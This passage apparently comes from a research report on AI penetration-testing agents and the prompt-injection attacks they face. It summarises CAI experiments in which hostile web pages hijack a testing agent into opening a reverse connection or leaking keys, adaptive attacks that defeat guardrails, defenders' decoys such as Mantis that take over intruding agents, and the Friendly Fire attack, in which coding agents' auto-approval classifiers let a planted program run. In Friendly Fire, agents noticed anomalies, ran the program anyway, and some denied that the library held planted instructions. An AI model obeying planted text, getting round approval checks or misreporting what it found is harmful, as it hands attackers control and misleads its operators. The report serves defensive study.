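This is reasonable evidence that the agents could follow a clear scope for several hours. They had a long list of permitted targets with real weaknesses, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. The agents in AISI's July 2026 incidents, by contrast, were stuck on a single exercise.

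The study is much weaker evidence that agents can resist manipulation, since it doesn't describe any hostile text that the agents met. Even if each of the five runs that produced findings had met one hostile instruction and ignored it, an exact 95% confidence interval would still include a true failure rate of up to 52%.

Outsiders could have left text for an agent to read, since both versions of ARTEMIS found shared folders where unauthorised users could write files. The mixed version also reported research servers that allowed anonymous access and hosted malware, presumably left by an intruder. But in 2025 an intruder on a university network had little reason to expect a language model to read those files.

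The monitors could easily see an attack on a forbidden machine, but they might not have noticed if text on a server had made an agent abandon a promising lead or leave a weakness out of its report. That would have looked like one of the ordinary mistakes the agents were already making.

### Limits of the comparison

The professionals had ten hours of active work over up to four days, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. A short test probably favours an agent that can investigate several machines at once. A longer one would give people more time to return to leads they had noted and to use one weakness to reach another.

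The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show whether ARTEMIS or the professionals would have got as far against defenders trying to stop them. Running several sub-agents at once may make an intruder easier to notice.

The study covered only ten professionals, one run of each version of ARTEMIS and one network. Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for proper statistical tests. Only 0.2 points separated the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS from the professional in eighth place. Tester 1, who won, also had a head start, having done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine.

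ARTEMIS may have had help too, from a professional's work on the same network. In an appendix, the researchers compare its approach with Tester 2's and mention that they designed a "v2 scaffold" based on this analysis. They don't make clear whether either of the scored runs used that scaffold.

The logs date from September 2025, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now far behind the newest ones. By December 2026, two newer models had completed AISI's Zero Energy range. ARTEMIS's second place is therefore best read as a minimum for what agents can do on a network like Stanford's. Its mistakes are harder to extrapolate from, because a newer model may misread fewer pages but will still depend on what the pages contain.

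### Two other records from real systems

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI used models to test a copy of the cloud platform its researchers work on. The copy had the same defences as the original but contained no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

Over two weeks, the models found several serious weaknesses, including a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. One model found it for less than £150, and model fees for the whole project were under £1,000. A basic commercial detection system raised no alert about the autonomous agent, but a more advanced one flagged some of its behaviour.

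False and exaggerated reports were a problem here too. Models that only read the platform's source code produced the most high- or critical-severity reports, but many of the weaknesses were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. Although this method was the easiest to start, it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort through the results.

Criminals have also used similar software. Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates agents working towards a goal. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used it to try more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. The model fees were about $5,000, or $50 per success. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken.

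Satter's figures come from Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who found the hacker's control panels open on the internet. Reuters examined the Cairn records itself to identify the victims, and some of the companies confirmed a breach. Fagerland's report, *Inside Cairn* (2026), counts over 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels that he links to this hacker or group. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reprints the Reuters story, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

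The hacker succeeded on about 8% of the sites, which would be a poor result for a penetration tester with one client. But each attempt cost only about $4 on average, and a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim can ignore the failures.

Another group had a higher success rate against fewer targets. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports findings by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, attackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10 of them.

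## The CAI experiments: web pages that take over the testing agent

In August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning ran experiments on how a testing agent responds to hostile text, which the Stanford study couldn't show. They used web pages written to take over agents built on CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework for penetration testing. According to Dev and Nath, CAI works with many language models and divides a test among several specialised agents. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works for Oracle, discovered and reported the weakness.

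### From an ordinary reply to a takeover

In the attack they describe most fully, the researchers sent an agent to examine a web server they controlled. The agent first requested basic information about the server, received an ordinary reply, and concluded that the service was legitimate and worth examining further.

The agent then requested the full page, which contained planted instructions disguised as evidence of a security weakness. It reported that it had found a vulnerability, worked out that the planted command would open a connection to another machine, and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped it there. Outside the laboratory, the command would have given an attacker control of the agent's computer less than 20 seconds after first contact.

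In another demonstration, the agent sent its own machine's settings, including an access key, to the researchers' server. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning point out that someone running a decoy server could collect such keys from many testers. Defenders can also use planted text against agents that attack them, as a system called Mantis does.

### Why a testing agent is an easy target

A testing agent has to look for signs of weakness and act on them, and this one had instructions to automatically exploit any it found if it could. Once the planted text looked like a finding, the agent acted on it as part of its normal task, so the attacker didn't need to persuade it to abandon that task.

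The command itself also looked normal, because a successful attack often ends with the target's machine opening a connection back to the tester. This connection would instead have given the attacker access to the tester's machine. The agent had described the connection in its log but treated opening it as the next step of the test.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that training adds to the problem, because models have read a lot of security writing in which someone finds a weakness and then exploits it. They didn't test this explanation. More broadly, Dev and Nath point out that existing guardrails assume human supervision, single exchanges, trusted input and text-only output, and that autonomous testing agents violate all four assumptions.

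### Why the labels failed

CAI already wrapped the server's replies in labels that told the model to treat the replies as data, but the takeover still succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the labels made the text seem more trustworthy to the model. They don't report a comparison with and without labels, so their results show only that the labels weren't enough. The labels' failure fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models respond to how a text sounds and hardly at all to its label.

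The researchers trace the weakness to attention, the calculation that determines how much each token in a text influences the others:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

For each token, the model scores a query (in *Q*) against the key (in *K*) of every token it can draw on. Dividing the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key, keeps them in a workable range. The softmax function then turns them into weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the tokens' values (in *V*). The formula doesn't include who wrote each token, so text from a stranger can get as much weight as text from the operator.

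Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that models of this design can't maintain a boundary between instructions and data. The attention formula alone doesn't establish that. A model learns its queries and keys in training, which can also teach it to give less weight to commands in a tool's output. Newer models differ greatly in how often planted instructions work on them, which would be hard to explain if the architecture made such a boundary impossible.

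### How the paper can report both 91.4% and 100%

The researchers wrote 14 variants of the attack and tried each one ten times. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded, and a takeover took about 20 seconds on average. Success rates for different kinds of attack ranged from 70% to 100%. The paper doesn't break the results down by language model, so it's unclear how much they depended on the model.

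The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which is the share of the 14 variants that worked at least once. The least successful variant worked in 7 of its 10 attempts.

For a single visit to the hostile page, 91.4% is the better estimate of the chance that an agent is taken over. Over repeated visits, the chance of at least one takeover approaches 100%. If visits were independent, even the variant that worked 70% of the time would have a 97% chance of working at least once in three visits.

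The paper describes the systems in these 140 attempts as unprotected, but elsewhere it reports that every variant initially succeeded despite active guardrails. CAI's earlier guardrails evidently failed against all 14 variants.

### Four layers of guardrails

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then built a defence with four layers:

1. A sandbox isolates the agent, so that a takeover is less likely to reach the operator's own machine.
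2. A check on the agent's web tools looks for signs of planted commands in a server's reply before the model reads it. It also labels outside content as data.
3. A check on new files stops the agent from saving scripts that contain certain disguised commands.
4. Further checks examine what enters the model and what it tries to do, using fixed patterns and some analysis by AI.

With these guardrails in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. A language model normally takes much longer than 12 milliseconds to reply, so the fixed patterns probably did most of the checking.

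The drop from 128 successes to none is far too large to be chance, so the guardrails clearly stopped these attacks. If the true failure rate were 2.1%, a run of 140 attempts without a single takeover would happen only about 5% of the time. The result therefore makes rates much above 2% unlikely for these attacks. (The stricter two-sided interval used for earlier results in this report would put the limit at 2.6%.)

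Even this limit holds only if the 140 attempts were independent. A fixed pattern either matches a page or it doesn't, so trying the same page ten times adds little information. If each variant counts as one trial, the result is 0 of 14, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 19% for the failure rate. Neither limit applies to new kinds of attack, because the 14 variants weren't a random sample of what attackers might write.

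The researchers also designed the guardrails with these attacks in mind. One check looks for a combination of wording and symbols found in their own attack pages, so blocking those pages is weak evidence that it would block a page written by someone else. The same team designed the attacks, the defence and the test, and one of its two members works for CAI's developer.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but its results section doesn't explain how the researchers measured it. To establish such a rate with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 harmless replies without one false alarm. The rate matters for a testing agent because a vulnerable server may return plenty of suspicious content, and a guardrail that withholds it could hide a real weakness.

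The sandbox is different because it doesn't have to recognise hostile text. But Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that an attacker could escape through a flaw in the sandboxing software. A sandboxed agent also stays connected to the client's systems, because the test requires it.

The researchers write that their protections "exhibit inherent fragility". They expect new model abilities to create ways around the guardrails, and note that a defender must block every method of attack because an attacker needs only one that works. Their claim of complete protection therefore covers only the attacks they tested.

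### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Replaying a fixed set of attacks shows whether a defence stops those attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and uses the result of each attempt to revise the attack until one works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against planted instructions and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

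Two results from Nasr and colleagues bear directly on CAI's guardrails. They tested spotlighting, a defence that marks parts of the text so the model can tell which to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also tested four filters that try to detect hostile text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several guardrails didn't solve the problem, though the researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

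In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger with a hostile web page might lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them large computing resources because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The automated attacker also received the filters' confidence scores as feedback. These advantages are less artificial for CAI because the framework is open source, so an attacker can install it and practise against its guardrails in private.

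Nasr and colleagues didn't test CAI, but other defences have shown the same pattern. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a program that rewrites a tool's output to remove planted instructions. The program failed noticeably only when attackers knew about the defence and had ten rounds to refine their text.

Tests of a commercial product offer an even closer parallel to CAI's 0 of 140. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with automatic checks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. By the same calculation as before, 0 of 720 would mean a failure rate of at most about 0.4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack and succeeded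 roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) also ran a replay test, in *AutoPI*, but interpreted it more cautiously. They took attacks that had already worked on an undefended agent and replayed them once, unchanged, against three defences that restrict what an agent can do. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. They treat these figures as lower bounds, since an attacker who adapted to each defence might do better. The defences also lowered the agent's success rate at its ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

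### How well newer models resist

Guardrails matter less if the model itself doesn't follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a public competition that measured how well agents resist such instructions. In its 41 scenarios, agents used tools, worked on code or operated a graphical interface. Participants controlled one piece of outside text and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened.

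The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable to CAI's 91.4%, because they include every unsuccessful draft, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning repeated 14 finished attacks.

The attack success rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5% and 35% figures for Opus 4.5 come from the same results, as do the 91.4% and 100% figures for CAI.

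Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, which is closer to the CAI tests. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 transferred especially well, working 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

Unlike most real attackers, participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to manipulate the agent, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update the competition every quarter because fixed tests soon go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that the company's latest models score so well on common robustness tests that the tests reveal little.

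The most recent independent figures come from Damianakis and Psounis, who published in November 2026. They used AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle office, banking and travel tasks. No single adaptive attacker broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, even with hundreds of attempts at each. The best attacker broke 84.1% on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

The standard AgentDojo attack, which is fixed, succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios on Haiku 5.5, close to the adaptive attack's 6.2%. On Qwen3.6-35B it succeeded in only 10.4%, which greatly understated that model's vulnerability to the adaptive attack. An evaluator who ran only the fixed attack could not have known which low score to trust.

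The setting also affects how well an agent resists attack. In Anthropic's own tests, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, the rate would have passed 78% after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some tasks were easy to break while others withstood nearly every attempt.

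The table collects the results that measure how often attackers succeeded at least once. The tests differ too much to rank the models.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | About 12,000 in total | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | About 19,600 in total | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
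| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use | 150 per scenario | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo | Up to 529 per scenario | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentDojo | Up to 41 per scenario | 84.1% |

Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rose from 40% to 64% when Google restricted the attacker to a single technique. A general search had evidently not fully exploited that technique, so even an adaptive test can overstate a model's resistance.

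Damianakis and Psounis couldn't afford to test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so the evidence on these comes mainly from their developers. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own figure. If 97.13% is the share of attempts blocked, about one attack in 35 gets through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt-injection test included.

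Damianakis and Psounis also note from the same document that when Anthropic trained the model to recognise planted instructions in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted in. This weakness could affect anyone who relays a target's replies to a model by hand, as PentestGPT's first operators did.

### No current figures for security testing

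None of these measurements of newer models comes from a penetration test. The competition's scenarios included sorting email, shopping and fixing code, and AgentDojo covers similar office work. Anthropic ran its tests in coding and computer-use settings. The coding scenarios are the closest to penetration testing, because testing agents also read files and repositories written by strangers, a risk examined in the Friendly Fire experiments.

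Resistance in those settings may not carry over to penetration testing. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task but clearly against the user's interests. In a penetration test, the user often wants the agent to run attack commands, so the agent has to judge whose machine a command will affect and who suggested it. Attacks in the competition succeeded least often in coding, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for other tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, models may resist attacks less well in security testing, which their safety training probably covers less.

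The CAI results date from August 2025, and the best current models would probably resist those 14 pages much better. But no one has yet measured how these models would do against pages written specifically for them by someone who had practised on the same agent.

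## Mantis and later work: defenders who plant text for attacking agents

Defenders can also exploit the weakness that lets a hostile web page take over a testing agent, because a network's owner controls much of what an intruding agent reads. The owner can plant content that legitimate users have no reason to open but an automated intruder will read and act on. Depending on its design, this content can reveal the agent, slow it down or stop it.

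Security teams have long used honeypots and honeytokens (fake passwords or keys that raise an alarm when used) against human intruders. Since 2024, researchers have adapted both to target language-model agents. Some designs use prompt injection, while others only give the agent false information.

### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, October 2024) presented Mantis, an open-source system that runs decoy services next to a machine's real ones. The decoys look easy to break into. Mantis sends its planted instructions only after an agent has broken into a decoy, because a break-in is evidence of hostile intent. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. A person who visits a decoy normally doesn't see the instructions.

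In its passive mode, Mantis leads the attacking agent into an endless set of fake folders, which wastes the agent's time and its operator's money. In its active mode, Mantis tricks the agent into giving the defender control of the machine the agent runs on.

The researchers tested Mantis against an automated version of PentestGPT and two other agents, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. All three ran on GPT-4o, and the first two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three machines that Hack The Box rates "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents captured the flag in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they captured it in 11 of 450 runs. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of those 450 runs.

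Pasquini and colleagues chose very easy machines because an agent that quickly finds a real weakness gives a decoy little time to work. But a decoy usually took even fewer steps to break into than the real service, so the results depend on agents trying the easiest target first. Mantis failed mostly when an agent couldn't get into the fake web service and turned to a real one.

In the passive mode, Mantis succeeded if the agent was still exploring fake folders when it reached the limit of 30 rounds. No agent tried to leave, but one might have done so in a longer test. The attacker's cost depended on how the agent kept track of earlier results. The automated PentestGPT copies recent results back into its prompt, so its operator paid for the same long folder lists several times. AutoPenAgent cost less to run because it summarises its results.

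### A thesis that warned the agents

At about the same time, Heckel set up a network with one decoy and one vulnerable machine for a Cambridge master's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024). The decoy's text was meant to persuade the agent that its attack was wrong, to make it run a command directly, or to lure it into running a fake attack tool that would open the agent's machine to the defender. Heckel tried each version three times per model, with and without warning the agent that its scan results might contain a prompt injection. The table shows how often the defence worked.

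| Purpose of the text | Agent warned? | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade it to stop | No | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Persuade it to stop | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Make it run a command | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Make it run a command | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lure it to a fake tool | No | 1.5 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lure it to a fake tool | Yes | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

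Moral appeals almost never worked. The warning let GPT-4o recognise a direct command as an attack, but the model still ran the fake tool every time. Llama tended to inspect the tool and run out of steps before using it. These differences between models are only suggestive because there were so few trials. Even 3 successes out of 3 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

Heckel also points out that the defence depends on how the attacker built the agent. If ordinary software does the early scanning and the model takes over only after a break-in, the model may never see the planted text.

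### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented at USENIX Security, is the broadest study of such defences. It introduces 15 techniques for the three aims named in its title, and only one technique requires prompt injection.

Cloaking hides valuable machines and files. The defender might convince the agent that a weakness no longer exists, make important details hard for a model to read, or distract the agent. Honey exposes the agent. It includes bait that a skilled person would probably recognise, and fake credentials that reveal whether a person or a model copied them. Traps delay the agent or end its attack. Some flood it with useless leads or make it repeat the same steps, while others trigger its safety training so that it refuses to continue. The most aggressive traps get the agent to run the defender's code.

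The researchers first tested the techniques separately. They planted each of 249 pieces of text in 17 kinds of material that agents commonly read, which gave 4,233 test items. They showed these to PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each running on four models. The average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used only the five best techniques in the five best kinds of material, the rate rose to between 76% and 87%.

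These figures partly measure what the agent accepted as true rather than how the attack turned out, because a piece of false information counted as a success if it entered the agent's summary of what it knew, even if the agent might later have ignored it. Adding prompt injection helped a few techniques but made most less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then ran complete attacks with PentestGPT and GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, five of them easy, four medium and two hard. They attacked each machine three times without defences and three times with ten planted items, while two certified testers supervised. The agent gained initial access in 14 of the 33 attempts on undefended machines, but never identified a way into a defended one.

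The paper describes this as a 100% success rate on 11 machines. On four of them, however, the agent never gained initial access even without the defences, so the clearest evidence comes from the other seven. The test used only one agent and one model.

False leads worked well partly because they crowded out true ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave PentestGPT one obviously valuable task and then added irrelevant ones. The agent's accuracy in choosing the valuable task fell from 100% to about 20% once the list reached about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens, which is far below the context limit of any model they tested.

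### Agents that expect deception

An attacker who knows about these defences can prepare for them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested several ways to prepare, using PentestGPT and GPT-4o, and measured how often each one also made the agent reject harmless text.

| Preparation | Planted items that still worked | Harmless items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | – |
| Warning with examples of similar traps | 74.0% | 8.1% |
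| Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Instructions that describe the techniques | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Majority vote among several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |

The instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but they made the agent so suspicious that it could hardly have carried out an attack. The researchers argue that an agent has to act on uncertain information, so it will either trust some traps or miss real opportunities. They add that even the majority vote would fail against enough traps. If each has a 14.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is

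1 − 0.858¹⁰ ≈ 0.78,

or 78%. This assumes that the traps work independently, but an agent that recognises one would probably recognise similar ones.

Attackers did much better in a newer study, *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), which gave one group of agents information about how common honeypots differ from real services. A second group used the same models and tools without this information. Across 1,544 attack reports, the informed agents identified 97% of the honeypots and the uninformed agents 19%. The informed agents mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both groups collected the telltale evidence about equally often, but the uninformed agents didn't interpret it as a sign of deception.

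The two studies tested different kinds of decoy, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Widely used honeypot software has known flaws that an attacker can look up. False statements planted among a company's own files give an attacker nothing similar to look up, and an agent may have nothing to check them against. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that an attacker could disable one type of honeypot and make another report false information, so a badly maintained decoy can mislead the defender.

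### Newer models and newer defences

The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies are now old. No later study described here reran Mantis or *Cloak, Honey, Trap* on current models, although the teams released their code. Studies from 2026 instead tested new designs that rely less on persuading the agent to obey.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a language model read a web application's source code and plan decoys for it. Ordinary software then monitored each visitor. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked where the model had predicted, the software sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so those attacks could still succeed, but only against the copy.

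They tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table counts the tasks on which the agent broke into the real application and those on which it broke into only the copy.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target, no defence | Real target, with defence | Copy only, with defence |
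|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 defended tasks had no valid run, but the drop is still much too large to be chance. Every agent was instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so mild suspicion wasn't enough to defeat the defence. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the defence with simply blocking the same visitors, so it's unclear how much the deception adds. An attacker who keeps changing identity might also escape the diversion.

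The same paper summarises two other designs from 2026 that leave the real weakness within the agent's reach. AgentSnare, which builds decoys during the attack, prevented every real break-in on 15 tasks. AgentTrap, which places false targets beside the real one, lowered the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

A decoy may also add little protection once the owner has fixed the underlying weakness. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran 60 sessions in which a small model tried to steal records through a leaked key. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak in place. It failed in all 20 sessions with the leak closed, and in all 20 with the leak closed and a fake key in place of the leaked one. The fake key prevented no additional thefts, but it let the system detect and cut off the model in 19 of its 20 sessions.

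In an exploratory run with a different small model, the agent ignored decoys placed beside the real leak and went straight for the genuine key. Ghifiardi concludes that bait has to lie on the agent's path. Mantis's fake services were on that path in practice because they were the easiest way forward.

Two of Mantis's three designers have since worked with new co-authors on methods that don't need a successful injection (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). *Say Shibboleth* notes that models and their scaffolds increasingly resist planted instructions. Its decoys make an attacking agent supply information, such as a written record, before it can reach its goal. The researchers used the agent's writing and behaviour to identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, with about 90% accuracy. This can help a defender track intruders, but it doesn't stop them.

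### Legitimate software that takes the bait

Defenders who plant decoys have traditionally assumed that only an intruder would touch them. That assumption is less safe when a company's own staff and customers also use agents. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a planted one it found, and lost its access. This was a single case with a small model, but a more capable agent might make the same choice if the planted key looked newer or more powerful than its own.

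Ghifiardi treats contact with bait as strong evidence, not proof, and responds in a way the owner can reverse. The experiment blocked only the client that had used the key, for 15 minutes. Mantis responds only after a break-in, which should protect most harmless visitors. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues say that planted material must not confuse legitimate users or break the system, but they didn't measure its effect on a company's own agents. For example, a false statement that a machine is fully patched could mislead the owner's maintenance agent.

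Roh and colleagues sent a simple program through their protected applications after 117 attacks, and the defence never diverted it. The program only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files, the actions most likely to resemble an attack. The researchers expect some mistakes in real use and advise owners to keep a way to release wrongly diverted visitors, who would otherwise stay on the fake site.

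### The objection to striking back

Another problem with taking over an attacker's machine is that the defender breaks into a computer without its owner's permission. The owner may be an innocent person whose machine the attacker had already taken over, or a tester the company has hired. Mantis's break-in rule applies to hired testers as well as criminals, since both try to break in.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical concerns in 2024. They confined the experiments to controlled machines and offered the passive mode as an alternative with wider uses. They also noted that a careful attacker can isolate the agent so that taking over its machine achieves little. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues are more critical, describing Mantis's active mode and similar methods as "not generally applicable" because such methods can count as hacking back.

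Heckel envisaged the authorities using the access to shut down the attacker's machine. The thesis also proposes building triggers into models so that defenders could stop an attacking agent without sending code to anyone else's computer. Developers would have to add these triggers, and people who download an open-weight model might remove them.

Without using prompt injection, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three of their main test agents to run untrusted code. In their ethics section, they address the risk that others will misuse the techniques and argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers, but they don't discuss whether a defender may lawfully enter an attacker's machine. The milder defences can be justified without settling that question, because a fake file on the defender's own system can delay an intruder without touching anyone else's system.

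### What decoys do to a test report

An authorised testing agent reads the same planted material as an intruder, so its report can be wrong. In the tests of *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, each machine had the same weaknesses in its defended and undefended runs. A client who saw only the defended runs would have received 11 reports listing no way in, although the same agent had broken into seven of those machines in the undefended runs. The lack of findings showed how well the decoys worked on that agent. A person, or an agent that knew what to look for, might have found the weaknesses.

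Decoys can also produce false findings. Roh and colleagues tested ARTEX against the defence described above and a version that added new bait during the attack. Across 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30, and on 20 of those it had no working attack. In five of the 30 reports, it correctly called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. However, the two agents had different instructions and reported their results differently, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

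A diverted attack creates a less obvious error. An agent that breaks into the isolated copy may have found a real flaw in the application, which the client should fix, but it would be wrong to report that it had reached the client's real data.

Telling the agent to expect decoys doesn't reliably solve this. An agent as suspicious as the one that rejected 94% of harmless text would also miss real weaknesses, and the client would again receive a nearly empty report. It is better for the client and tester to agree in advance which decoys will stay active. Testing with them switched off shows the network's weaknesses, and repeating the test with them on shows whether they detect or delay an intruder. Any decoy that counterattacks should be off in both tests, because it would take over the tester's machine.

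## Friendly Fire: agents that inspect untrusted code and files

Companies also use agents to inspect software that other people wrote. Most programs depend on free libraries from strangers, and an agent can search a library for weaknesses much faster than a person. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, showed that anyone able to tamper with a library could use such an inspection to run a harmful program on the inspector's machine.

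### The experiment

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack, which its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf call Friendly Fire. They took a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates, and added a harmful program along with files that made it look legitimate. They then asked a coding agent to carry out security testing on the folder. They tried the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, using standard installations without plug-ins or special settings files.

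The attack works only if the user has switched on a mode called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. In this mode, an AI classifier approves commands that look safe and asks the user only about the rest. The companies promote it as safer than letting the agent run any command. Claude Code's auto-mode had withstood every attack in the outside test Anthropic commissioned.

With all four models, the agent ran the harmful program without asking the user. The project's documentation presented the program as part of a routine security check, so running it appeared to be part of the agent's task. Milanov and Khlaaf didn't go on to try to gain higher privileges or reach other machines.

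The researchers had written the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but the models ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained planted instructions, both answered no.

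The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but don't give a success rate. Claude Code had stopped a cruder attack earlier in the year, when the maintainer of a software-testing tool planted an instruction to delete code. Heckel's 2024 tests of GPT-4o showed a similar difference between direct commands and subtler bait.

### The vendors' response and the argument over a fix

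The AI Now Institute told both companies about the attack and offered to help them reproduce it, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reported that neither company replied to a request for comment before publication. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no patch to wait for and that criminals were not known to have used the attack.

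In the previous six months, Anthropic had released three patches for attacks that used configuration files. Those files make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder. Friendly Fire uses an ordinary documentation file, which doesn't trigger that question.

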